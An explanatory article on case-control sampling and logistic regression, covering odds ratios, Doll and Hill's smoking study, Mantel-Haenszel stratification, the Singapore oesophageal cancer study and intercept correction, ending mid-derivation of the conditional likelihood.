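# Case-control sampling and rare-events logistic regression: correcting estimates from data enriched with cases

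## Why researchers sample by outcome, and what it distorts

Case-control sampling is a research design for rare outcomes. The researcher collects all, or nearly all, of the units in which the outcome occurred (the cases) and only a fraction of the rest, then compares the two groups. Epidemiologists developed the method to study disease, and economists who use it call it choice-based sampling. Its companion technique, rare-events logistic regression, fits the usual regression model for yes-or-no outcomes to data with few events, and corrects the estimates for how the researcher drew the sample and for the scarcity of events.

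The biostatistician Norman Breslow, in *Case-Control Studies*, traces the design back at least to 1843, when Guy compared the occupations of men who had pulmonary consumption with those of men who had other diseases. By 1992 researchers were publishing more than 200 population-based case-control studies a year, and low cost and short duration explain much of that growth. But cases make up a far larger share of the sample than of the population, so some quantities calculated from the sample are wrong, occasionally by a factor of hundreds, while others are correct.

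### Risk, rate and odds

A cohort is a defined group that researchers follow over time, so they can in principle find every case in it. An exposure is the characteristic whose relation to the outcome they want to study, such as smoking. In *Fundamental Measures of Disease Occurrence and Association*, Breslow and Day (1980) imagine a cohort of 10,000 people followed for three years. Of the 10,000, 3,000 are exposed, and 382 people in the cohort fall ill.

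| | Exposed | Unexposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 175 | 207 | 382 |
| Non-cases | 2,825 | 6,793 | 9,618 |
| Controls (a 10% sample of the non-cases) | 283 | 679 | 962 |

The last row shows a cheaper version of the study, in which the researcher interviews all 382 cases but only one in ten non-cases, for a total of 1,344 interviews instead of 10,000. The non-cases interviewed are the controls, which are units sampled to represent the population that produced the cases.

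Risk is the probability of the outcome within a stated period. In the full cohort, it is 175 of 3,000 (5.8%) for the exposed and 207 of 7,000 (3.0%) for the unexposed. The risk ratio is the first risk divided by the second, or 1.97. Odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it, which is 175/2,825 (0.0619) for the exposed and 207/6,793 (0.0305) for the unexposed. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.03.

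A rate divides the number of events by observation time instead of by the number of people. Breslow and Day give the example of 50 mice that received the carcinogen benzo[a]pyrene. Seven skin tumours appeared between days 180 and 299, during 5,415 mouse-days of observation, so the rate was 1.29 per 1,000 mouse-days. A mouse that dies or develops a tumour stops adding time to the denominator, so the rate accounts for animals that leave the experiment early. In the cohort of 10,000, Breslow and Day set the rates at 2 cases a year per 100 exposed people and 1 per 100 unexposed, which gives a rate ratio of exactly 2.

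The same cohort yields ratios of 1.97, 2 and 2.03. These differences are negligible for most purposes, but they stay small only while the outcome is uncommon. If the risks were 80% and 50%, the risk ratio would be 1.6 and the odds ratio 4, so reading the odds ratio as "four times as likely" would greatly overstate the risk ratio. Researchers accept this drawback because sampling by outcome leaves the odds ratio unchanged.

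### Logistic regression in outline

A table of four counts can handle only one yes-or-no exposure. Breslow and Day (1980), in *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, give the more complex example of estimating the risk of lung cancer for a 55-year-old man who has worked 30 years as a telephone linesman and smoked 20 cigarettes a day since his late teens. No study contains enough such men to estimate their risk separately. A regression model assumes a formula that connects the risks of similar people, so each group's estimate also uses data from similar groups.

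In logistic regression the formula applies to the logarithm of the odds. If P is the probability of the outcome and x is a covariate (the name for an exposure, or any other characteristic, once it enters a regression), then

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βx

The left side is the log-odds, which equals 0 when P is 50% and about −6.9 when P is 0.1%. It can take any value, so a straight-line formula on the right never produces a probability below 0 or above 1.

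The intercept α is the log-odds for someone with x = 0. The slope β is the increase in log-odds per unit of x, so e^β is an odds ratio. In the cohort above, with x = 1 for the exposed and 0 for everyone else, the intercept is log(207/6,793) = −3.49 and the slope is 0.71, and e^0.71 gives back the odds ratio of 2.03. Adding the intercept and slope gives −2.78, the log-odds for the exposed, which converts to their risk of 5.8%.

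Each additional covariate has its own slope, and the model then assumes that odds ratios multiply. If smoking doubles the odds and heavy drinking triples them, the model gives a heavy drinker who smokes six times the odds of someone who does neither. Researchers can relax this assumption by adding an interaction term, which lets the combined odds ratio differ from the product.

Software estimates the intercept and slopes by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Suppose 3 people out of 10 have the outcome and there are no covariates. If each person has probability p of the outcome, the probability of those particular ten results is p³(1 − p)⁷. This is about 0.0017 at p = 0.2, 0.0022 at p = 0.3 and 0.0010 at p = 0.5, and it is highest at exactly p = 0.3. With covariates, P differs from person to person, and the software chooses α and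 all the slopes together to maximize the probability of the data.

### Why enrichment pays

An odds ratio from a sample is uncertain, and a simple formula gives the approximate size of the uncertainty. Call the exposed and unexposed cases a and b, and the exposed and unexposed controls c and d. The variance of the log odds ratio is roughly

1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

*Method to estimate relative risk using exposed proportion and case group data* gives the standard error as the square root of that sum. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate on the log scale. The formula is a large-sample approximation. Significance tests on such tables rest on a similar approximation, and for these tests Breslow and Day give the rule of thumb, in *Classical Methods of Analysis of Grouped Data*, that all four expected counts should be at least 5.

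Because the formula adds reciprocals, the smallest counts dominate it. In the full cohort, the two case counts account for about 95% of the variance. The 9,618 non-cases, who would take up nearly all of the interviewers' time, account for the remaining 5%. The saving from dropping most of them is easy to work out:

| Design | People studied | Expected cases | Standard error of log odds ratio | 95% interval for odds ratio |
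|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cohort | 10,000 | 382 | 0.105 | 1.65 to 2.50 |
| All cases, 10% of non-cases | 1,344 | 382 | 0.125 | 1.59 to 2.59 |
| Random sample that ignores outcome | 1,344 | 51 | 0.287 | 1.16 to 3.57 |

The sample drawn by outcome gives estimates nearly as precise as those from the whole cohort, while a random sample with the same number of interviews is far less precise. A random sample would need about 7,100 people to match the precision of the sample drawn by outcome, even though the outcome occurs in almost 4% of the cohort. If it occurred in one person in a thousand, a random sample of 200 people would have about an 82% chance of containing no cases.

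How many controls are enough? Take n cases and m controls for each, and suppose the exposure has no effect, so that the same share p of both groups is exposed. The four counts are np, n(1 − p), mnp and mn(1 − p), and their reciprocals add up to

[1 / (np(1 − p))] × (1 + 1/m)

The efficiency of a study with m controls per case is the variance it would have with unlimited controls divided by its actual variance, which equals m/(m + 1). Efficiency is 50% with one control per case, 67% with two, 80% with four and 91% with ten. Going from four to five raises it from 80% to 83%. Extra controls can also make up for a shortage of cases. For example, 75 cases with 150 controls are as informative as 100 cases with 100 controls. Breslow notes, though, that equal numbers are best if cases and controls cost the same and only the total matters.

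Researchers therefore often stop at four controls per case, or at the four or five that Bertke, Hein and colleagues describe as common practice in *A Simulation Study of Relative Efficiency and Bias*. This custom assumes that exposure has little or no effect. Suppose 20 of 100 cases are exposed but only 2% of controls are, an odds ratio of about 12. Four controls per case then supply just 8 exposed controls, and the term 1/8 is larger than the rest of the sum combined. Efficiency is 33%, well below the 80% expected with no effect, and even ten controls per case raise it only to 55%. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis*, a study of infants, reports that extra controls can still help when fewer than a tenth of controls are exposed.

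A strict significance threshold is another reason to use more than four controls per case. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, examined studies, such as genetic ones, that test thousands or millions of associations at once and so require p-values far below the usual 0.05. They started with one control per case and a power of 0.2, meaning a 20% chance of detecting a real association. At the 0.05 threshold, even 100 controls per case raised the power only to 0.35. At the genetic threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, four controls per case raised it to 0.65, ten to 0.78 and fifty to 0.84. Their calculation contains the same m/(m + 1) rule, so going from four controls to fifty shrinks the standard error by about 10% under either threshold. That reduction raises power much more when an estimate must be over five standard errors from zero to be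 significant than when it needs to be only two.

This assumes that the extra controls are as suitable as the first ones. If the controls are badly chosen, adding more makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

### What enrichment distorts

If 100 people in a population of 100,000 have the outcome, the base rate (the share of the whole population with the outcome) is 0.1%. If a researcher studies all 100 cases and 100 controls, half the people in the sample are cases. Estimating the risk directly from this sample would give 50%, which is 500 times too high. The estimate depends entirely on how many controls the researcher recruits, so four controls per case would give 20% and ten would give 9%.

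Sampling by outcome also distorts comparisons of risk. In the three-year cohort, the sample of 382 cases and 962 controls gives a risk of 38% (175 out of 458) for the exposed group and 23% (207 out of 886) for the unexposed group. The true figures are 5.8% and 3.0%. The risk ratio in the sample is 1.64 instead of the true 1.97, while the odds ratio is still 2.03. Averages over the pooled sample are also skewed towards the cases, so 34% of the sample is exposed, compared with 30% of the cohort. In a logistic regression, the distortion affects the intercept but not the slopes. Since the intercept enters every predicted probability, the uncorrected model overstates everyone's risk.

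Correcting the distortion requires information from outside the sample. The most direct kind is the sampling fraction, the share of the cases, or of the non-cases, that the researcher sampled. In the population of 100,000, it is 100% for cases and about 0.1% (100 out of 99,900) for non-cases. Inverse-probability weighting weights each sampled person by one over their chance of selection, so each case counts once and each control counts 999 times. The weighted sample then adds up to 100,000 people, and the estimated risk returns to 0.1%. Breslow credits the approach to the survey statisticians Horvitz and Thompson (1952) and points out that it allows any analysis the full cohort would have allowed, including estimates of absolute risk. It requires the sampling fractions, however, and a researcher who recruits through a single hospital often cannot supply them, because nobody has a list of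 the people who would have gone to that hospital if they had fallen ill.

The same arithmetic applies to a failure-enriched dataset, which is a set of AI outputs or transcripts where failures are more common than in the usage it is meant to represent. If 500 of 1,000 transcripts contain a failure because someone searched for them, the 50% rate does not estimate how often the system fails.

Sampling fractions can differ between cases and non-cases by any amount, but within each group they must not depend on exposure. In an example from Breslow and Day, the study still samples 10% of exposed non-cases but only 5% of unexposed non-cases, perhaps because the unexposed are harder to reach. The odds ratio falls from 2.03 to 1.02, so an exposure that doubles the odds of disease appears harmless.

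## Smoking and lung cancer: the odds ratio

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained only part of the increase, and the two main suspected causes of the rest were polluted air and tobacco. In 1947 the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill planned a case-control study to investigate both. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported the results for smoking.

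### The London hospital study

Twenty London hospitals agreed to notify the researchers of patients admitted with cancer of the lung, stomach, colon or rectum. An almoner (a hospital social worker) interviewed each patient using a set list of questions. For each lung cancer patient, the almoner also interviewed a control patient without cancer, of the same sex and five-year age group, who was in the same hospital at about the same time. If several patients qualified, the almoner took the first on the ward lists whom the ward sister thought fit for interview.

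Between April 1948 and October 1949 the hospitals reported 2,370 cancer patients. Doll and Hill left out 150 who were 75 or older, because they doubted that the very old could give reliable histories, and 80 whose diagnosis had already changed. The almoners did not interview 408 of the remaining 2,140, mostly because the patient had gone home, was too ill or had died, but no patient refused. After checking the diagnoses, Doll and Hill had 709 lung cancer patients, 649 of them men, and 709 controls.

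Smoking habits change over a lifetime, so the almoners asked when people had started and stopped, how much they smoked before their illness, the most they had ever smoked, whether they smoked pipes or cigarettes, and whether they inhaled. Anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker. The almoners reinterviewed 50 controls at least six months later. The answers changed somewhat, but Doll and Hill judged them reliable enough to show large differences between groups.

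A more serious worry was that the almoners nearly always knew which cancer a patient had, and might have probed harder for smoking in lung cancer patients. Misdiagnosis made it possible to test this, because the almoners had interviewed 209 people who they wrongly believed had lung cancer. If these people had smoked like all the patients without lung cancer, about 37 would have been non-smokers and 21 would have smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. The actual numbers were 35 and 16, so the almoners' belief had not inflated the histories.

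### An estimate that rests on two men

| Men | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 647 | 2 | 649 |
| Controls | 622 | 27 | 649 |

Almost every man in the study had smoked, so the comparison depends on the few who had not, who made up 0.3% of the cases and 4.2% of the controls. The odds ratio is (647 × 27) / (2 × 622), or 14.0. Chance is a very poor explanation for the difference, since Doll and Hill calculated a probability of 0.00000064. But the size of the odds ratio is highly uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 59. The variance of its logarithm is 1/647 + 1/2 + 1/622 + 1/27 = 0.54, and 0.5 of that comes from the two non-smoking cases.

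Moving one case between the smoker and non-smoker columns changes the estimate a great deal. With three non-smokers among the cases the odds ratio would be 9.3, and with one it would be 28. Misclassification was quite possible. One man whose hospital notes described him as a non-smoker told the almoner that he had smoked very heavily until a few years before.

A comparison among smokers avoids the problem because it does not depend on the two non-smokers. Of the men who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, 168 were cases and 84 controls; of those who smoked fewer than five, 33 were cases and 55 controls. The odds ratio between the heaviest and lightest smokers is 3.3, with an interval of 2.0 to 5.5. Among women, who smoked less, the odds ratio for smokers against non-smokers is 2.5, with an interval of 1.2 to 5.2.

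The odds ratio for men fell with more data. The American statistician Jerome Cornfield tabulated 14 studies of smoking and lung cancer in *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*. One study, which is the same size as the series that Doll and Hill had enlarged by 1952, has 7 non-smokers among 1,357 cases and 61 among 1,357 controls, giving an odds ratio of 9.1 (interval 4.1 to 20). All 14 studies found a higher risk in smokers, but the estimates ranged from 1.2 to 36.4, and the lowest and highest were each based on four or five non-smokers among the cases.

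### Why the odds ratio survives the sampling

Doll and Hill measured how often people with and without lung cancer had smoked. A smoker wants to know instead how much more likely smokers are than non-smokers to get lung cancer. In 1951, Cornfield published the algebra that connects the two. Suppose a population contains A exposed cases, B unexposed cases, C exposed non-cases and D unexposed non-cases.

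The odds of exposure are A/B among cases and C/D among non-cases. The odds of disease are A/C among the exposed and B/D among the unexposed. Both pairs give the same ratio:

(A/B) / (C/D) = AD/BC = (A/C) / (B/D)

Now let the researcher sample a fraction f of the cases and a fraction g of the non-cases, whatever their exposure. The expected counts in the sample are fA, fB, gC and gD, and the fractions cancel:

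(fA × gD) / (fB × gC) = AD/BC

So Doll and Hill did not need to know what share of London's lung cancer patients, or of its healthy population, they had interviewed.

The last step goes from odds to risks. Write R₁ = A/(A + C) for the risk among the exposed and R₀ = B/(B + D) for the risk among the unexposed. Since C/(A + C) is 1 − R₁ and D/(B + D) is 1 − R₀, rearranging gives

R₁/R₀ = (AD/BC) × (1 − R₁)/(1 − R₀)

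If both risks are small, the final factor is close to 1, which is why the odds ratio and the risk ratio were nearly equal in the cohort of 10,000.

For the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio, the disease has to be rare among both exposed and unexposed people, which is a stronger condition than being rare overall. If a disease affects 1% of a population, and 30% of the cases but only 0.5% of everyone else were exposed, then 38% of exposed people have the disease. The odds ratio is 85 and the risk ratio is 53. Cornfield's version of the condition excludes this example, because it requires the prevalence of the disease to be small compared with the shares of non-cases who are exposed and unexposed.

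Cornfield also pointed out that case-control studies, as researchers usually ran them, compare the risks of *having* a disease, which can differ from the risks of developing it. The distinction mattered little for lung cancer, because the disease was usually fatal and patients survived for a fairly constant time after detection. His formulas also give each group's absolute risk if the researcher can get the overall disease rate from another source.

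### Combining strata

A correct odds ratio can still mislead if the cases and controls differ in some other way that affects the disease. Take an invented study of whether carrying matches causes lung cancer:

| | Cases with matches | Cases without | Controls with matches | Controls without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 72 | 18 | 32 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Non-smokers | 1 | 9 | 6 | 54 | 1.0 |
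| Everyone | 73 | 27 | 38 | 62 | 4.4 |

Carrying matches does not change the odds of lung cancer among smokers or among non-smokers. It appears to quadruple the odds in the combined table only because smokers are more likely to carry matches and to get lung cancer.

Mantel and Haenszel (1959), in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, gave a formula that keeps the groups (strata) apart and still produces one number. In stratum i, let a and b be the exposed and unexposed cases, c and d the exposed and unexposed controls, and T their total. The summary odds ratio is

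R = Σ(aᵢdᵢ/Tᵢ) / Σ(bᵢcᵢ/Tᵢ)

For the matches, the numerator is 72 × 8/130 + 1 × 54/70 = 5.2 and the denominator is 18 × 32/130 + 9 × 6/70 = 5.2, so R is 1. The formula is a weighted average of the strata's odds ratios, with weights bᵢcᵢ/Tᵢ that roughly reflect how much information each stratum holds. A stratum with no cases or no controls adds nothing to the numerator or denominator.

Adjustment can also raise an estimate. Mantel and Haenszel compared women who smoked more than a pack a day with women who had never smoked, for two types of lung cancer. The odds ratio was 7.1 before stratifying by age and occupation and 10.7 after. They warned that a summary figure can hide real variation between strata and advised readers to look at the separate figures too. They thought that assuming the same relative risk in every stratum was usually untenable, so they saw little point in the laborious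 maximum likelihood calculation of a common value.

When each stratum is a single matched pair, the formula reduces to the number of pairs in which only the case was exposed, divided by the number in which only the control was. Doll and Hill's table does not show how the 29 non-smoking men were paired. If no pair contained two non-smokers, the matched odds ratio is 27/2, or 13.5. If one pair did, it is 26/1, and if two did, it is infinite. Matching therefore does not reduce the estimate's dependence on the two non-smoking cases.

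Mantel and Haenszel wanted a case-control study to reach the same conclusion as a forward study, which follows a cohort. They estimated that a forward study would need about 500 times as many people as a case-control study to detect a tenfold increase in a disease that otherwise struck 10 people per 100,000. They added that a forward study would not settle causation, because people would still choose for themselves whether to smoke.

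### Fisher's objection

Stratifying adjusts only for variables the researcher has measured. Doll and Hill had considered whether an unmeasured common cause might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer decades later, but wrote that they could not envisage one. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed genotype as such a cause.

In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, a collection of his letters and lectures, Fisher (1959) compared the smoking habits of male twins in Germany. Among 51 identical pairs, 12 (24%) had distinctly different habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs (52%). A critic suggested that identical twins might copy each other. Fisher answered with British data, mostly on women, in which 23 of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth had similar habits. So genes plausibly influence smoking. But to explain the association between smoking and lung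 cancer, the same genes would also have to affect lung cancer very strongly, and the twin data provided no evidence on that.

Fisher put more weight on an odd result in Doll and Hill's data. Among smokers, 62% of the lung cancer patients said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the controls. Fisher wrote that anyone who believed smoking caused the disease should also believe that inhaling protected against it. The result was a fair puzzle but weak evidence, because the difference disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed, allowing for age and sex.

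Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, replied in 1959 by asking how strong a hidden factor would have to be. Suppose smoking has no effect and a factor X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have X, the risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers is

R = [1 + p₁(k − 1)] / [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

Multiplying the denominator by p₁/p₀ gives p₁/p₀ + p₁(k − 1), which is larger than the numerator because p₁/p₀ is greater than 1. So R is always less than p₁/p₀. R also cannot exceed k, because the numerator is at most k and the denominator is at least 1.

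For X to explain a ninefold risk, it must therefore be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and must raise the risk at least ninefold. In practice the requirements are stricter. If 90% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers had X, for example, it would need to multiply the risk by about 19. *Smoking and lung cancer* concluded that nobody had found or even suggested such a factor. Fisher never replied, according to Schield, a statistician who has collected material on Cornfield's work.

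The argument depends on how large the true risk ratio is. If it were 3.3, the bottom of the interval from Doll and Hill's 1950 table, X would need to be only 3.3 times as common among smokers, and such a factor would be easier to imagine. The inequality also does not rule out a strong confounder. In a 2009 commentary that Schield quotes, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke objects to a common misreading of the inequality, that researchers should disbelieve any relative risk below 3. He thinks small associations have more possible explanations but may still be causal.

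*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the rejection of Fisher's idea more to time trends than to algebra. Lung cancer had become common within a few decades, too fast for a change in people's genes to be the cause. Fisher conceded that genotype could not explain the rise, but argued that smoking could not either, since lung cancer had increased faster in men while smoking had increased more in women. Doll and Hill had already given the likely explanation in 1950. Most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently started, so a disease that takes decades to develop would not yet have appeared in them.

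### Following the doctors

In 1951 Doll and Hill began the prospective study by sending a questionnaire to every doctor in the United Kingdom whose address the British Medical Association had. They chose doctors partly because doctors have to stay on a register and are easy to trace. By 1954 the early deaths had confirmed the excess of lung cancer among smokers. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reported on 50 years of follow-up of the 34,439 men who gave usable answers. These men had described their smoking before they developed lung cancer, so neither a diagnosis nor an interviewer who knew of one could have biased their answers.

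The cohort also showed effects of smoking that a study of lung cancer patients could not. Smoking raised mortality from many other diseases, and lung cancer accounted for less than half of the excess deaths. Men born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking cigarettes died about 10 years earlier, on average, than men who never smoked. Of those born in the 1920s, 43% of cigarette smokers died between the ages of 35 and 69, compared with 15% of non-smokers.

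Doctors who stopped smoking at 60, 50, 40 or 30 gained about 3, 6, 9 or 10 years of life, respectively. Fisher had dismissed earlier evidence about people who quit because they might differ genetically from those who continued. That explanation would fit the doctors' results only if the relevant genes also predicted the age at which a man stopped. In 1996, researchers came closest to testing his hypothesis directly by studying identical twins of whom only one smoked. Lung cancer was more common among the twins who smoked.

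## Oesophageal cancer in Singapore: logistic regression and matched controls

Stratifying works well for one exposure and one or two variables that might distort the comparison. With several suspected causes, many strata contain too few people. De Jong, Breslow and colleagues (1974), in *Aetiological factors in oesophageal cancer in Singapore Chinese*, compared patients with the disease to other hospital patients on diet, alcohol, tobacco and social background. Suppose they had sorted the men by only four variables, namely dialect group, drinking samsu (a liquor distilled from grain), cigarettes in four bands, and how many of three drinks they took "burning hot". That would have made 64 strata for 80 male cases. Logistic regression needs to estimate only one slope for each covariate.

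The team fitted the regression as if they had followed a cohort. Breslow (1996), in *Statistics in Epidemiology*, later acknowledged that this ignored both the sampling by outcome and the matching of each case to particular controls. Ignoring the sampling did not distort the slopes, and ignoring the matching distorted them very little. The most obvious way to account for the matching would have made them much worse.

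### The hospital study

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) sponsored the study, and Breslow and Day reanalysed the data on men in IARC's *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*. Each of the 80 cases had four controls within five years of his age, two from his own hospital ward and two from an orthopaedic unit. Their slopes, which allow for the matching, convert to these odds ratios:

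| Covariate | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkien or Teochew dialect group, against Cantonese or other | 3.5 | 1.9 to 6.7 |
| Samsu drinker, against abstainer | 1.7 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| 20 cigarettes a day, against none | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| Each drink (tea, coffee, barley wine) taken burning hot | 2.2 | 1.6 to 3.0 |

By these figures, the odds of oesophageal cancer were more than ten times as high for a man who took all three drinks burning hot as for a man who took none of them burning hot. A man's dialect group indicates where in China his family came from. De Jong and colleagues suspected that Hokkien and Teochew speakers had a higher risk partly because they drank more beverages burning hot. They also warned that nobody had measured the temperature of the drinks, which the patients described themselves after falling ill.

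Later evidence has supported the finding. IARC now classes very hot drinks, at 65°C or more, as probably carcinogenic, although *Hot beverage intake and oesophageal cancer in the UK Biobank* notes that the evidence came mainly from hospital case-control studies in South America, which share the weaknesses of the Singapore design. Papier, Gaitskell and colleagues (2026), in *Hot Drinks and Oesophageal Cancer*, avoided the worst of these weaknesses by following 977,282 British adults who had stated their preferred drink temperature in advance. Those who liked their drinks very hot had 3.17 times the risk (interval 2.49 to 4.03) of squamous cell carcinoma, one of the two main types of oesophageal cancer, compared with those who liked them warm.

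### Why the slopes survive

Suppose a person with covariate x has probability P of being a case. A researcher samples a fraction f of the cases and a fraction g of the non-cases, whatever their x. Among people who share the same x, a proportion fP enter the sample as cases and g(1 − P) enter it as controls. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sampled person with that x is a case is

P* = fP / [fP + g(1 − P)]

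The probability of being a control has the same denominator, so it cancels from the odds:

P*/(1 − P*) = (f/g) × P/(1 − P)

If the population follows the logistic model, log(P/(1 − P)) = α + βx, and taking logarithms gives

log(P*/(1 − P*)) = [α + log(f/g)] + βx

The sample therefore follows a logistic model too, with the same slope and a higher intercept. Keeping every case and 1% of the non-cases adds log(100), or 4.61, to the intercept. In the cohort of 10,000 people, keeping 10% of the non-cases adds log(10), or 2.30. The slope stays at 0.71, and the intercept rises from −3.49 to −1.19, which is the log of 207/679, the odds among unexposed people in the sample.

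The argument is the same with any number of covariates, and it does not need the disease to be rare.

### Correcting the intercept

Subtracting log(f/g) from the fitted intercept restores the population's intercept, and with it everyone's absolute risk. Researchers often do not know f and g but do know the base rate. Write τ for the base rate and ȳ for the share of cases in the sample. If the population has N people and the sample n, then f = nȳ/(Nτ) and g = n(1 − ȳ)/[N(1 − τ)]. The sizes N and n cancel from the ratio, and the corrected intercept is

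α = α* − log{ [(1 − τ)/τ] × [ȳ/(1 − ȳ)] }

where α* is the intercept that the software reports. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, call this prior correction and point out that τ can come from a census, or from a random sample that records the outcome and nothing else. Epidemiologists usually credit the method to Prentice and Pyke. Econometricians credit Manski and Lerman, who in turn credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

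If the base rate is 0.1% and half the people in the sample are cases, the correction subtracted from the log-odds is log(999 × 1), or 6.91. A person whose uncorrected risk is 50% has log-odds of 0 in the sample and −6.91 in the population, which is a risk of 0.1%. An uncorrected risk of 90% becomes 0.9%. If the true base rate is instead 0.2%, all the corrected odds are about half what they should be, but the error doesn't change the ranking of people by risk.

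Without outside information or further assumptions, researchers generally cannot use case-control data to estimate any quantity that depends on how risk varies across the whole population, as *A Unified Three-Stage Weighting Framework for Causal Inference and Mediation Analysis* (2026) notes. The Singapore study had no base rate for the population its hospitals served, so it could estimate only the odds ratios.

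### What Anderson, and Prentice and Pyke, proved

Bayes' rule shows that case-control sampling preserves the slope, but not that ordinary logistic regression will estimate it correctly or give correct standard errors. Ordinary logistic regression treats the covariates as given and the outcome as random. In a case-control study, the researcher fixes the number of cases and controls, and their covariates are random. The proper likelihood is therefore the product of the probabilities of each person's covariates given their outcome. Those probabilities depend on the distribution of the covariates in the population, which the researcher usually does not know.

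One solution is to assume a distribution for the covariates. In early studies of coronary heart disease, researchers assumed that covariates such as blood pressure followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with the same variance in people with and without the disease. For a single covariate, the slope is then the difference between the two groups' means divided by the variance. If the assumption is true, no other method is more precise. But *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata* advises against using this method to estimate relative risks, because the bias can be severe when the assumption is false. A covariate such as samsu drinking, which is either 0 or 1, is far from normally distributed.

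In 1972 J. A. Anderson proved that researchers don't need any such assumption if the covariates are discrete, with a limited set of values, like the number of drinks taken burning hot. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression to the case-control data, as if the outcome had been random, gives the maximum likelihood slopes. *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) extended the result to covariates of any kind and showed that the standard errors of the slopes from the ordinary fit are valid in large samples.

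The reason is clearer if we describe the sample instead of the population. Let q(x) be the expected share of the sample, cases and controls together, with covariate x. A case has covariate x with probability P*q(x)/ȳ, and a control with probability (1 − P*)q(x)/(1 − ȳ). The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over everyone in the study. The P* and 1 − P* factors make up the ordinary logistic likelihood, and only they contain the slopes. The q(x) factors reach their maximum when q matches the observed shares, and ȳ is a constant that the researcher chose.

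However, P* and q cannot vary independently, because the average of P* over the sample must equal ȳ. Ordinary logistic regression with an intercept satisfies this constraint because, at the maximum, its fitted probabilities always add up to the number of cases. So maximizing the ordinary likelihood also maximizes the proper one.

Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*, showed that in large samples no other method can give more precise estimates from the same data unless the researcher makes assumptions about the distribution of the covariates. The full justification for what the Singapore team did in 1974 was thus developed in stages, most of them later.

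### When the slopes do move

All of this assumes that the model specifies the log-odds correctly. *Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers* (2025) notes that otherwise the fitted slopes change with the ratio of cases to controls. This is a reason to weight the sample back to the population. Robust standard errors do not solve the problem, because a badly wrong model still converges to the wrong slope, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains.

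The log-odds do not have to be linear in the covariates. *Retrospective-prospective symmetry in the likelihood and Bayesian analysis of case-control studies* (2012) describes a wider class, the multiplicative intercept models, in which the log-odds equal a free intercept plus some function of the covariates. Sampling by outcome multiplies everyone's odds by f/g, which changes only the intercept, whatever the function is.

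Probit, the main alternative to logistic regression, cannot absorb the effect of the sampling in its intercept. It sets P equal to the area under the standard normal curve to the left of α + βx. If α = −3 and β = 1, the probabilities at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 0.13%, 2.3% and 15.9%. Keeping every case and 1% of the non-cases multiplies the odds by 100, so the probabilities in the sample become 11.9%, 70.0% and 95.0%. On the probit scale these are −1.18, 0.52 and 1.64. The steps between them are 1.70 and 1.12, whereas both were 1 in the population, so the slope is wrong and the relationship is no longer linear. *Regression for partially observed variables and nonparametric quantiles of conditional probabilities* (2007) calls logistic regression the only parametric model that is stable under this kind of sampling. A researcher who prefers probit has to include the sampling in the likelihood.

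The derivation also assumed that f and g are the same for every x. If they vary, the amount added to the log-odds at each x is still log(f/g) for that x, and any variation in log(f/g) with x changes the slope. In the earlier example, where 10% of exposed non-cases and 5% of unexposed ones were sampled, the added amounts were log(10) and log(20), so the slope fell by log(2), from 0.71 to 0.02.

Hospital controls can introduce bias, since the illness that put them in hospital may be related to the exposure. The Singapore team could partly check for this because they drew controls from both the ward and the orthopaedic unit. The two groups had similar exposure histories, which is reassuring, though comparing them would not reveal a bias common to both.

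### Matched sets and the conditional likelihood

In one respect sampling in Singapore certainly did depend on a covariate. The researchers picked controls to resemble the cases in age, so a healthy man of 65 was much more likely to enter the study than a healthy man of 25. The term log(f/g) therefore varied with age. It does no harm if each age group has its own intercept to absorb it. Taken to its limit, this reasoning treats every case and his four controls as a separate stratum:

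log(P/(1 − P)) = αᵢ + βx for everyone in matched set i

The men's data then need 80 intercepts, none of which is of interest. Conditional logistic regression eliminates them. For each set, it uses only the probability that the observed case, rather than one of the controls, would be the case, given everyone's covariates and the fact that the set contains exactly one case.

Call the case person 0 and the M controls persons 1 to M. Person j has odds oⱼ = e^(αᵢ + βxⱼ), and his probability of disease is oⱼ(1 − Pⱼ). The probability that person 0 is a case and nobody else is works out as o₀ times the product of (1 − P) over the whole set. If the only case were person j, the probability would be oⱼ times that same product. Dividing the first expression by the sum over every possible case cancels the product, leaving

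o₀ / (o₀ + o₁ + … + o_M)

Each of these odds contains the factor e^αᵢ, which cancels as well:

e^(βx₀) / [e^(βx₀) + e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βx_M)]

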